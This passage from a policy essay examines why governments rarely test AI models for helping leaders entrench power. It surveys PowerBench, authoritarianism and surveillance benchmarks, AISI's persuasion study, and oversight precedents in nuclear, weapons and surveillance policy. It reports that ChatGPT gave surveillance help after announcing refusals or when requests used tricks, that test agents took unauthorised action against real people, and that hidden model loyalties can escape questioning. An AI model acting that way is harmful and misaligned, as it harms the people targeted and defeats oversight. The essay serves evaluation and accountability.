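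This fits the interest explanation, but it also fits the inherited priorities of security agencies, which have long looked for foreign propaganda. It may also have helped that DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could test them without asking the company for anything. Official interest in Chinese models has continued since the halt to CAISI's own reports. In July 2026 AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, though it concerned hacking rather than politics.

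The White House has also acted on the political leanings of American models. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", under which agencies should buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The administration thought that staff at American companies had built left-wing views into their products. This concern is unrelated to foreign espionage, and the subject is highly contentious.

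Neither political sensitivity nor the old habits of security agencies can fully explain what American officials leave out, because those officials were willing to judge a model's politics when the likely offender was a Chinese or Californian company. The administration went ahead even though, as *AI Integrity* warns, any official assessment of bias involves a subjective view of what counts as neutral.

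Agencies could even use the order to test for the government's own influence. A model that always takes the president's side is not ideologically neutral, so an agency could reject it under the order as written, though officials might not dare to. The order also gives companies a reason to guess what the White House will consider neutral, which is the kind of pressure FAI worries about.

China takes political testing much further. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) describes a test of 20 models with 2,303 questions in six categories, based on China's rules on political and other content. Five of the 11 international models, including some from the Claude and GPT series, met the compliance threshold. Evidently, a government that wants models to refuse its citizens' requests can measure the models' political behaviour at scale.

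Companies and researchers look for foreign abusers too. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that it attributed to China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool meant to find human rights protests on social media and report them to the Chinese authorities. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and Neudert (2026) drew on more than 2,100 real influence operations linked to authoritarian states. They tested 17 models and found that most would help with such operations at least some of the time. The operations in their benchmark target people in other countries, so it doesn't cover propaganda that a government aims at its own voters.

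### AISI's study of political persuasion

Britain provides the best counterexample to the idea that governments avoid testing politically useful capabilities. In December 2025 the journal Science published an AISI study of how well AI models change people's political opinions. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The team compared the changes with those in control groups.

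Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both mattered more than using a bigger model or tailoring the argument to the person. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

This research is close to a set of instructions for a governing party that wants to win an election. The party could train a small, cheap model to persuade and tell it to cite many factual claims, some of them wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of a government department, paid for the research and made it public. AISI has also run a large study of how people use chatbots for political information, and it wrote in its trends report that models are becoming more persuasive as more people use them to research political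 issues.

The study is strong evidence against the explanation that official testers fear political subjects, at least in Britain. It is also some evidence against the idea that governments keep politically useful findings to themselves. AISI also seems willing to publish findings that embarrass it. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. That disclosure is evidence against the explanation that the institute practises strategic ignorance.

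The study is weaker evidence about tests that would restrain ministers. The government can still use a persuasive model after the study's publication, and so can the opposition. This means that s, the chance that a safeguard would take away the commissioner's gain, was close to zero in the formula for the value of a test. Foreign interference in elections was also an ordinary reason for ministers to want the answer.

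### Tests by universities and other outsiders

Outsiders have published a series of related tests since mid-2025. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2025), among the earliest, examined whether models lean towards democratic or authoritarian values. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark published in October, has 585 requests across 34 countries and seven subjects, including surveillance and political manipulation. Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, complied with as many as 97–98% of the requests in some categories, such as propaganda. The benchmark partly overlaps with Hall's eval, which came out five months later and which he called the first systematic one of its kind.

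*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, the EU, Russia and the United States with questionnaires that psychologists use to measure authoritarian attitudes. All the models gave a substantial share of authoritarian answers, though the share fell sharply on more realistic tasks. Adding a simple authoritarian system prompt (standing instructions that an operator sets and users usually don't see) made 15 of the 17 models promote authoritarianism more. A government agency that buys a model normally writes its own system prompt, so results for the ordinary version may be too reassuring.

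The closest match to the example of the intercepted messages is *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026). Between March and May 2026, Hussain and Nicholas Vincent, at Simon Fraser University in Canada, typed 110 requests into ChatGPT's public website. Half were plain requests, such as one for the technical specifications of a hidden network of microphones in an apartment. The other half used tricks to get around the safeguards. ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 that used tricks. Sometimes it announced a refusal and then supplied the instructions anyway.

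Hussain warns against treating these figures as ChatGPT's general compliance rate, because the researchers developed the requests by testing them on the model. Some requests were also for ordinary technical work, such as a multi-camera face recognition system. Still, the study shows that two people with a web browser can examine a model's help with surveillance in detail.

In PowerBench, models refused power-shifting requests more often when they were set in government than in the average setting, though they were also more cautious about other awkward requests there. Models were more reluctant to help AI agents than human users, and the odds of refusal roughly doubled for power-shifting requests. That might slow down a ministry that gives such work to agents, unless the agents claim to be human. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for the main test. In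 a preliminary check of eight models, reasoning lowered refusals on average.

| Test | Who ran it | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and colleagues | Researchers at universities and institutes in Canada, the US, India and elsewhere | Compliance with socially harmful requests | Up to 97–98% for one open model in some categories |
| Hall | A Stanford political scientist | Resistance to authoritarian requests | From full resistance to about 20% on plain requests; very little in code |
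| Einwiller and colleagues | University of Passau | Authoritarian attitudes | A system prompt worsened 15 of 17 models |
| Quelle and colleagues | Pattrn, which monitors influence operations | Help with foreign influence operations | Most models helped at least sometimes |
| Hussain | Simon Fraser University | Help with surveillance | Substantial help with 33 of 55 plain requests |
| Martorell and colleagues | Mostly researchers in Buenos Aires | Refusal of requests that shift power | 23.6% refusal of power grabs |

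BlueDot Impact paid for PowerBench, while Hall names no sponsor. Passau and Simon Fraser are public universities, so taxpayers support some of this research indirectly. But academics chose the subjects, and none of the organisations that ran the tests was a state testing institute.

Like PowerBench, most of these tests measure a model's willingness to help rather than how useful its help would be, but together they are evidence against the claim that power concentration is too hard to measure. Their dates fit the timing explanation fairly well, because almost all of them came out after Forethought's report in April 2025. If that explanation is right, official institutes are about a year behind the universities, which would not be unusual for a government.

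### How far the evidence should move an opinion

An example with invented probabilities shows how to weigh these comparisons. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that government interest is the main cause of the missing tests and a 50% chance that one of the rival explanations is. They think governments would omit the tests with probability 0.9 if the interest explanation is right and 0.8 if a rival is right. On learning that governments do omit the tests, they should multiply the odds by 0.9/0.8, which raises the probability of the interest explanation only from 50% to about 53%, because the omission was likely either way.

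Now suppose they learn that independent bodies also omit the tests. They give this a probability of 0.5 under the interest explanation, since bodies with nothing to hide would be fairly likely to test. Under the rivals they give it 0.9, since a subject that is too new or too difficult for a government should be too new or too difficult for others. The odds become

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.45 / 0.72 = 0.625

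Odds of 0.625 to 1 are a probability of about 38%. If independent bodies do run the tests, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1 instead, and the odds become

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.08 = 5.625

which is about 85%. The answer therefore depends heavily on whom one counts as an independent body, since the companies' frameworks omit power concentration while several universities test for something close to it.

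| What the person learns, besides the governments' omission | Probability if interest is the main cause | Probability if a rival is | Interest explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | – | – | 53% |
| Independent bodies omit the tests | 0.5 | 0.9 | 38% |
| Companies omit them, perhaps to protect themselves | 0.8 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Companies omit them, but at least one university runs them | 0.5 × 0.95 | 0.9 × 0.8 | 43% |
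| Independent bodies run them | 0.5 | 0.1 | 85% |

The 85% figure is hard to defend because it assumes only a 10% chance, under the rival explanations, that anybody outside government would run such a test. Hundreds of university groups work on AI, and at least one would probably try even if the subject were new and the methods poor. The fourth row uses more realistic figures, with a 95% chance of at least one university test under the interest explanation and 80% under the rivals. It also counts the companies' omission and gives a result of 43%.

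The third row allows for companies' own conflicts of interest. If a company might be avoiding evidence about its chief executive, its silence is no longer surprising under a broad version of the interest explanation, and the person returns to even odds. Similarly, if the companies had copied their lists entirely from governments, their omission would add no information and the figure would stay at 53%.

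The rival explanations also need to be judged separately, because the same evidence affects them differently. Tests by universities count against the explanation that the work is too hard, but they are what we would expect if officials feared a political row, since academics have less to fear from one. AISI's persuasion study and the order on "woke AI" count against the explanation that officials feared a row. They are much weaker evidence against the explanation that officials took their priorities from security agencies and never considered their own government a possible perpetrator.

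## Testing bodies outside the executive

If governments avoid testing for their own misuse of AI out of self-interest, letting someone without that interest choose the tests should change what gets tested. No country is known to have tried this with AI, but the United States has tried something similar with nuclear reactors, weapons and surveillance.

### Nuclear reactors

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had the job of both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety, as the NRC's *History* explains. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is the agency that later took over the regulating.)

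By the late 1960s the AEC's safety staff worried most about a reactor losing its cooling water. The fuel could then melt and, in the much larger plants that utilities were ordering, break out of the containment building. Safety depended on an emergency system that would flood the core with water, but the AEC had very little experimental evidence that the system would work. The AEC had been planning a test reactor called LOFT since the early 1960s. An official NRC history attributes the project's constant delays to weak management, a design change and reduced funding. The AEC also diverted money from LOFT to fast breeder reactors, a new design it was keen to promote, despite complaints from its own regulators and expert advisers.

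In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran small preliminary experiments using an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break that had caused the leak. The model was too crude to show that real reactors were unsafe, but the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information from the Joint Committee, its overseers in Congress. At the time, it was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. The AEC fits both versions of the interest explanation, since it first neglected the test and then tried to hide an unwelcome result. In its favour, its chairman also asked the White House budget office for more safety research money.

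The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) put its regulators under a separate director in 1961 and moved them to a different site in 1963, but this separation was not enough. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) reports that President Ford signed a law breaking up the agency on 11 October 1974 and that its two successors opened the following January. One took over development, and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had five commissioners who would only regulate. In December 1978 the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) facility finally ran a loss-of-coolant experiment with a nuclear core, a test the AEC had neglected. The emergency cooling worked better than the models had predicted, so the test would probably have helped the AEC's case.

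The separation has weakened since. In 2024 Congress, with support from both parties, told the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy, which brings back a little of the old duty to promote it. In 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to decide on licences within 18 months and dismissed one of its commissioners.

### Weapons

Congress created the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after a series of weapons had reached troops without adequate testing. The best known was the M16 rifle, which jammed in Vietnam. At a Senate hearing that June, the Republican William Roth said that contractors wanted to reach production as fast as possible, and that Pentagon officials did too because "their reputations are at stake". Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019) reprints his statement. The armed services' own tests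 could be unreliable. Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* describes a trial in which testers planned to fire Soviet weapons at a Bradley armoured vehicle full of fuel and ammunition, but soldiers swapped the ammunition for cans of water the night before.

DOT&E is part of the Pentagon but separate from the officials who develop and buy weapons, and its director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. The services run the field tests, but DOT&E approves the test plans, watches the tests and writes its own assessment.

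The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined DOT&E's early work on six weapons. In *Weapons Testing* (1988), GAO found that every DOT&E report to Congress that it reviewed was incomplete, inaccurate or both, and that the errors consistently made the weapons look better than the evidence justified. DOT&E had no permanent director until April 1985 and too few staff in its first years.

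Nine years later, DOT&E was doing much better. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) studied 13 weapons and found that DOT&E's oversight made realistic and thorough testing more likely. DOT&E consistently pushed for more testing than the services wanted. It judged the M1A2 tank unsafe because the turret moved without a command and the machine gun could fire by accident. The Army claimed that further tests were unnecessary, but the tests went ahead, the faults showed up again, and the Army changed the design. With Joint STARS, a radar aircraft, the Air Force wanted to write "nothing significant to report" for periods when terrain had completely blocked the radar.

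GAO concluded that DOT&E's effectiveness depended on its independence and its right to report directly to Congress. Both have been challenged for decades. In December 1995 Senator David Pryor, who had helped write the 1983 law, warned colleagues that House and Senate negotiators were considering repealing it (Congressional Record (1995)). The attempt failed. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that, under President Biden, the public version of the office's annual report left out information on 22 programmes, including all performance data for a troubled Marine Corps helicopter.

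The deepest cuts came in May 2025, when Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that he said would save more than $300 million a year. According to a letter to Hegseth from two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, DOT&E went from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and its budget fell by almost 80% (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026)). They write that the remaining staff took on more programmes, sometimes in kinds of warfare they knew little about, and lost access to a central store of test data for about two months because the contractor that managed it had gone. The posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 by January 2026, so the office has recovered slightly. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year.

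On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. A defence official told Responsible Statecraft (*Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*) that the reports had moved to a secure network for authorised staff. The Pentagon's reason was that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences. This is a real possibility, but the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO) found that the files were still on the same public website on 17 August for anyone who knew the addresses. POGO posted its own archive and thinks the removal broke two laws, one requiring an unclassified annual report and another requiring the Pentagon to post such reports online.

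### Surveillance

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose staff reviewed Section 702 searches, is the closest precedent because it examines what a government does to its own citizens. Congress created it in 2004 and placed it inside the president's executive office. In 2007 White House officials made more than 200 changes to its first annual report, and its only Democratic member resigned in protest. Congress then re-established the board as an independent agency within the executive branch. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

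The new board had none of its members in place until 2012, because presidents of both parties were slow to nominate people and the Senate was slow to confirm them. In January 2014 it reported on an NSA programme that collected Americans' phone records in bulk. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A three-to-two majority also concluded that the programme had no proper legal basis. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

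That report depended on a leak as well as the board's independence, because the board took up the phone records only after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the programme in June 2013. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one member and no quorum.

### How well the precedents support the interest explanation

In all three cases a scandal or public controversy came before the reform, so it is hard to tell what caused the improvement. Legislators who have just read about jamming rifles will demand better tests no matter who runs them. GAO made this point about its own study in 1988. To credit the 1983 law with any change, GAO would have needed to compare the tests with ones from before the law and rule out other causes, such as greater attention from Congress.

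The 1997 case studies come closer to a fair comparison, because DOT&E and the armed services were judging the same weapon at the same time, and neither had newer information or an easier measurement problem. GAO attributed their disputes to different priorities: the services cared about cost and schedule as well as performance, while DOT&E cared only about testing performance. This is good evidence that a tester's interests affect how much it tests and how it describes the results.

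These cases are weaker evidence that an agency's interests can keep a subject from being tested at all. GAO found that the two sides typically argued about how, how much and when to test, not whether to. Even the AEC paid for hundreds of small safety experiments. Most of the official AI mandates leave out power concentration entirely, a bigger omission than anything the Army attempted with its tank.

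Congress is outside the executive and could already commission tests. Its members have a lot to lose from a self-coup, they can buy access to commercial models, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for them. Yet no committee is publicly known to have asked for a test of whether a model would help a president arrest legislators. An explanation based on self-interest does not predict this, unless the president's party is holding its members back, and timing and inattention explain it more easily.

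### An evaluator that answers to Congress

FAI wants Congress to set up an evaluator in GAO, or in a new body with similar protection from the executive, because it thinks no executive office has a reason to check whether a model is loyal to that office's own leaders. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models the government uses, including ordinary commercial ones. It would check that they put the law and the Constitution above any official, and it would report to Congress and publish what it could. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can establish and fund an independent testing authority. Nguyen, the former NSA official, also wants legislators to fund independent evaluation through the yearly defence and intelligence bills (Nguyen and Horowitz).

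GAO's appointment process protects it well. The president appoints its head with the Senate's consent, after a commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates. The head serves a 15-year term, which only Congress can cut short. Congress also sets GAO's budget.

GAO's access to models and its freedom to publish are less secure. A developer could hand over a commercial model's weights and training data, which auditors probably need to find a hidden loyalty. For a version such as Claude Gov, the law would have to bind the agency as well as the developer. GAO has auditors with security clearances, but intelligence agencies have long resisted its requests. Cleared auditors also need secure rooms for classified work, and the 2025 reorganisation left DOT&E's staff short of them. In July 2026 the Pentagon blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 fighter, saying that it contained controlled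 information, according to Responsible Statecraft. An evaluator in GAO would therefore be free to test for government misuse but might be unable to publish its findings.

A testing body outside the executive would also need some way to make agencies act. Officials who defended DOT&E to CNN noted that the office cannot legally stop a weapon, however bad the results. In the earlier formula, suppose the evaluator counts an expected harm of 1 from spies and criminals, as the well-meaning government did, plus 5 from the government's own officials. It gains nothing from misuse, so s·B is zero. If d, the chance that a test leads to a safeguard, is 0.3, a surveillance test is worth 0.3 × 6 − 1 = +0.8. If agencies can ignore the findings and d falls to 0.1, the value is −0.4, so an independent commissioner might reasonably skip the test too.

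### Audits by non-profits

FAI suggests that non-profits and independent researchers start auditing commercial models now, without waiting for Congress, since congressional offices mostly use the same products as the public. If audits become routine, a later decision to shut the auditors out will be more noticeable and provoke more backlash.

FAI also thinks AI companies might welcome this. A company pressed by an official to plant a loyalty in its model could answer that auditors would catch it. That would be true only if the auditors had better access than most outsiders have now, since questioning the model was not enough in the experiment FAI cites.

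A non-profit chooses its own directors and can publish what it likes, but it depends on donors, some of whom may have made their money in AI. Its staff usually have no security clearances and cannot see the government versions of AI models. Outsiders have already done productive work within these limits, including Hall's scenarios and PowerBench.

### Logs, alarms and tests of lawfulness

Forethought proposes giving GAO more capacity to audit AI in national security and monitoring how officials use the models day to day. Agencies would have to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would automatically report suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or to a body like the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. The proposal would also make it easier for whistleblowers in national security jobs to talk to Congress.

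If the intelligence director asked the model for the messages of opposition legislators, the surveillance court, unlike the model, would know whether a judge had approved the search, because the court would have issued the order. An alarm sent to the court would therefore let it catch a forged claim of authority that no test of the model could detect.

False alarms could overwhelm such a system. If an agency makes a million requests a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, the court receives 1,000 false alarms daily. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 21 people working full-time. The agency would also be running the computers that host the software, so somebody would have to test the system, perhaps by planting a hundred unlawful requests each month and counting how many reached the court.

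Forethought also proposes evaluations of lawfulness, which would measure whether a model follows the law in addition to its instructions. Open questions include which laws a model should have to follow and how it should judge whether an action would break one. Forethought thinks current methods for measuring qualities like this are inadequate. A legislature is better suited to write these tests than a ministry, since it wrote most of the laws. But someone still has to settle the disputed cases, and if a committee votes on them along party lines, the losing party will reject the test.

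### Tests by other countries' institutes

State testing institutes could also test on each other's behalf. Neither Britain's AISI nor the American CAISI has a stake in protecting the other country's leader, and they have already published a joint assessment of a Chinese model. Either could buy access to a commercial model and ask it to help the leader of an invented country postpone an election. Using an invented country would also avoid taking sides in anyone's domestic politics.

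But ministers still appoint the people in charge and pay for the work, and they may not want to offend an ally. A finding that an American model would help an American president stay in office could look like foreign interference, even if the test was careful. Foreign testers can also lose access, as the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against foreign users of two Anthropic models showed. And countries are very unlikely to let foreign testers examine models built for their own intelligence services, even those with clearances from a close ally.

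| Commissioner | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | Access to models | Clearances | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator in GAO | President and Senate, for 15 years | Congress | By law, if Congress passes one | Yes, but agencies can obstruct | Agencies can block sensitive material |
| Non-profit auditor | Its own board | Donors | Public versions; more if the developer agrees | Rarely | Free |
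| Committee or court that receives alarms | Party leaders, or the chief justice for the surveillance court | Congress | Logs of actual use | Yes | Mostly secret |
| Another country's institute | Foreign ministers | Foreign taxpayers | Public versions; more if the developer agrees | Only from its own government | Its ministers decide |

### When the leader's party controls the legislature

An evaluator that answers to the legislature is only as independent as the legislature is. Legislators from the president's party might protect the president, though the record is mixed. In 1983 a Republican-controlled Senate voted 91 to 5 to create DOT&E while a Republican was president. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits* lists Newt Gingrich and Dick Cheney among the supporters in the House. But faulty rifles embarrassed generals and contractors more than they embarrassed Ronald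 Reagan, whereas a test of whether an AI would help with a self-coup would concern the president's own conduct.

The response to the 2025 cuts is a more recent example. A Senate committee controlled by the president's own party, the Republicans, asked GAO to investigate them, and Congress passed a law, with Republican support, requiring the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Even so, the administration then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth 26 questions and set a deadline of 26 August, but as members of the minority they could not compel him to answer.

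Legislators can also close their own watchdogs or try to cut their budgets. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which Forethought would like to revive. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, though the final law left it roughly level. Legislators also don't always want testing done. The Joint Committee was as eager for breeder reactors as the AEC was, and it pressed for faster licensing while the safety work was unfinished.

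GAO gives requests from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as requests from its chair. An AI evaluator could do the same, so that the opposition could order a test without winning a vote. In Britain, the prime minister can nominate the public auditor, who serves for ten years, only with the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, who is by convention an opposition MP. Giving the opposition such powers matters more in a parliamentary system, where the government normally controls the majority.

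### Leaks and duplicated work

Every new body with access to a model's weights gives spies another place to steal them from. The evaluator could reduce this risk by working on the developer's or the agency's premises and taking nothing away. Much of the testing, such as having a model sort invented messages, needs no secrets.

The Pentagon's worry about AI and published reports applies here too, because a hostile government could learn from a list of weaknesses in American military models. The usual answer is to write two versions. Tom Christie, who ran DOT&E from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the law allowed for classified and unclassified reports. But the secrecy that protects soldiers can just as easily protect a department's reputation. When Christie explained why one report had stayed off the Pentagon's website, he said, "why advertise that our weapons don't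 work".

A second tester also costs money. The Pentagon defended the DOT&E cuts as "rooting out redundancies", and CAISI, the NSA and the armed forces would call an AI evaluator redundant too. It would not need to repeat their work on cyberattacks or pathogens. DOT&E mostly checks the services' plans and reanalyses their data, which is much cheaper than running separate trials, and it sometimes reaches a different conclusion from the same numbers. An AI evaluator could check and reanalyse the agencies' acceptance tests in the same way, and spend the rest of its money testing requests that nobody else has tried.

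### Slower adoption

Forethought takes seriously the objection that safeguards will slow military adoption, since democracies also have to compete with foreign rivals. The weapons record suggests that the delay would usually be modest. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) looked at 454 programmes that DOT&E had overseen in five years. The services reported serious disputes with the office over 42 of them, or about 9%. GAO examined ten of the worst disputes and found that DOT&E's concerns were valid in every one. Three of the ten had, or could have had, large effects on cost or schedule. In two of those, over a destroyer and the F-35, settling the dispute added hundreds of millions of dollars.

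DOT&E (2014) studied 115 delayed programmes and concluded that the faults found in testing, not the testing itself, caused the delays. A testing office could be expected to conclude this, but GAO has since made much the same argument, calling testing the "canary in the coal mine" for programmes whose plans were unrealistic from the start.

Understaffing a testing body also causes delays. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600% while its regulatory staff grew by 50%, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. If agencies must wait for an evaluator with a dozen staff, commanders will look for a way around it. Some may already be doing this with weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports on a fast-track route for new weapons.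 Only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on that route were on DOT&E's list in February 2026. GAO raised the concern that the services might be using fast routes to avoid testing.

Unlike a destroyer, an AI model may be replaced by its supplier before a year-long trial has finished, so an evaluator working at DOT&E's pace would always be reporting on old versions. But an evaluator can send a model thousands of written requests in a day, without a crew or a firing range. The evaluator can then rerun the same requests on each new version before the agency adopts that version.

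### Teaching an abuser what works

If a testing body measures how well models sort messages by political opinion, a would-be autocrat can use the results to choose which model to buy. This is true even if the body is independent of the executive, and publishing the results makes the problem worse. Refusal tests have a similar drawback, because a leader who learns that one supplier's model refuses to track protesters can switch to another supplier or demand a version that complies.

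An official can get some of that knowledge anyway by giving the model an order. Legislators and judges are less likely to have it, so they probably learn more from a published refusal rate than the official does. Capability tests need more care. The evaluator could publish how much clerical work a model saves and keep the instructions that got the best performance for a closed report, much as AISI describes cyberattacks without printing the commands. It could also keep its test requests private, as Scale does with DualChem.

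If only the president's officials see the full results in a closed report, a possible abuser learns what works and nobody else does. The evaluator would do better to send the same version to the agency and to the committee's majority and minority on the same day. Opposition members would then know at least as much about the model as the people who might use it against them.
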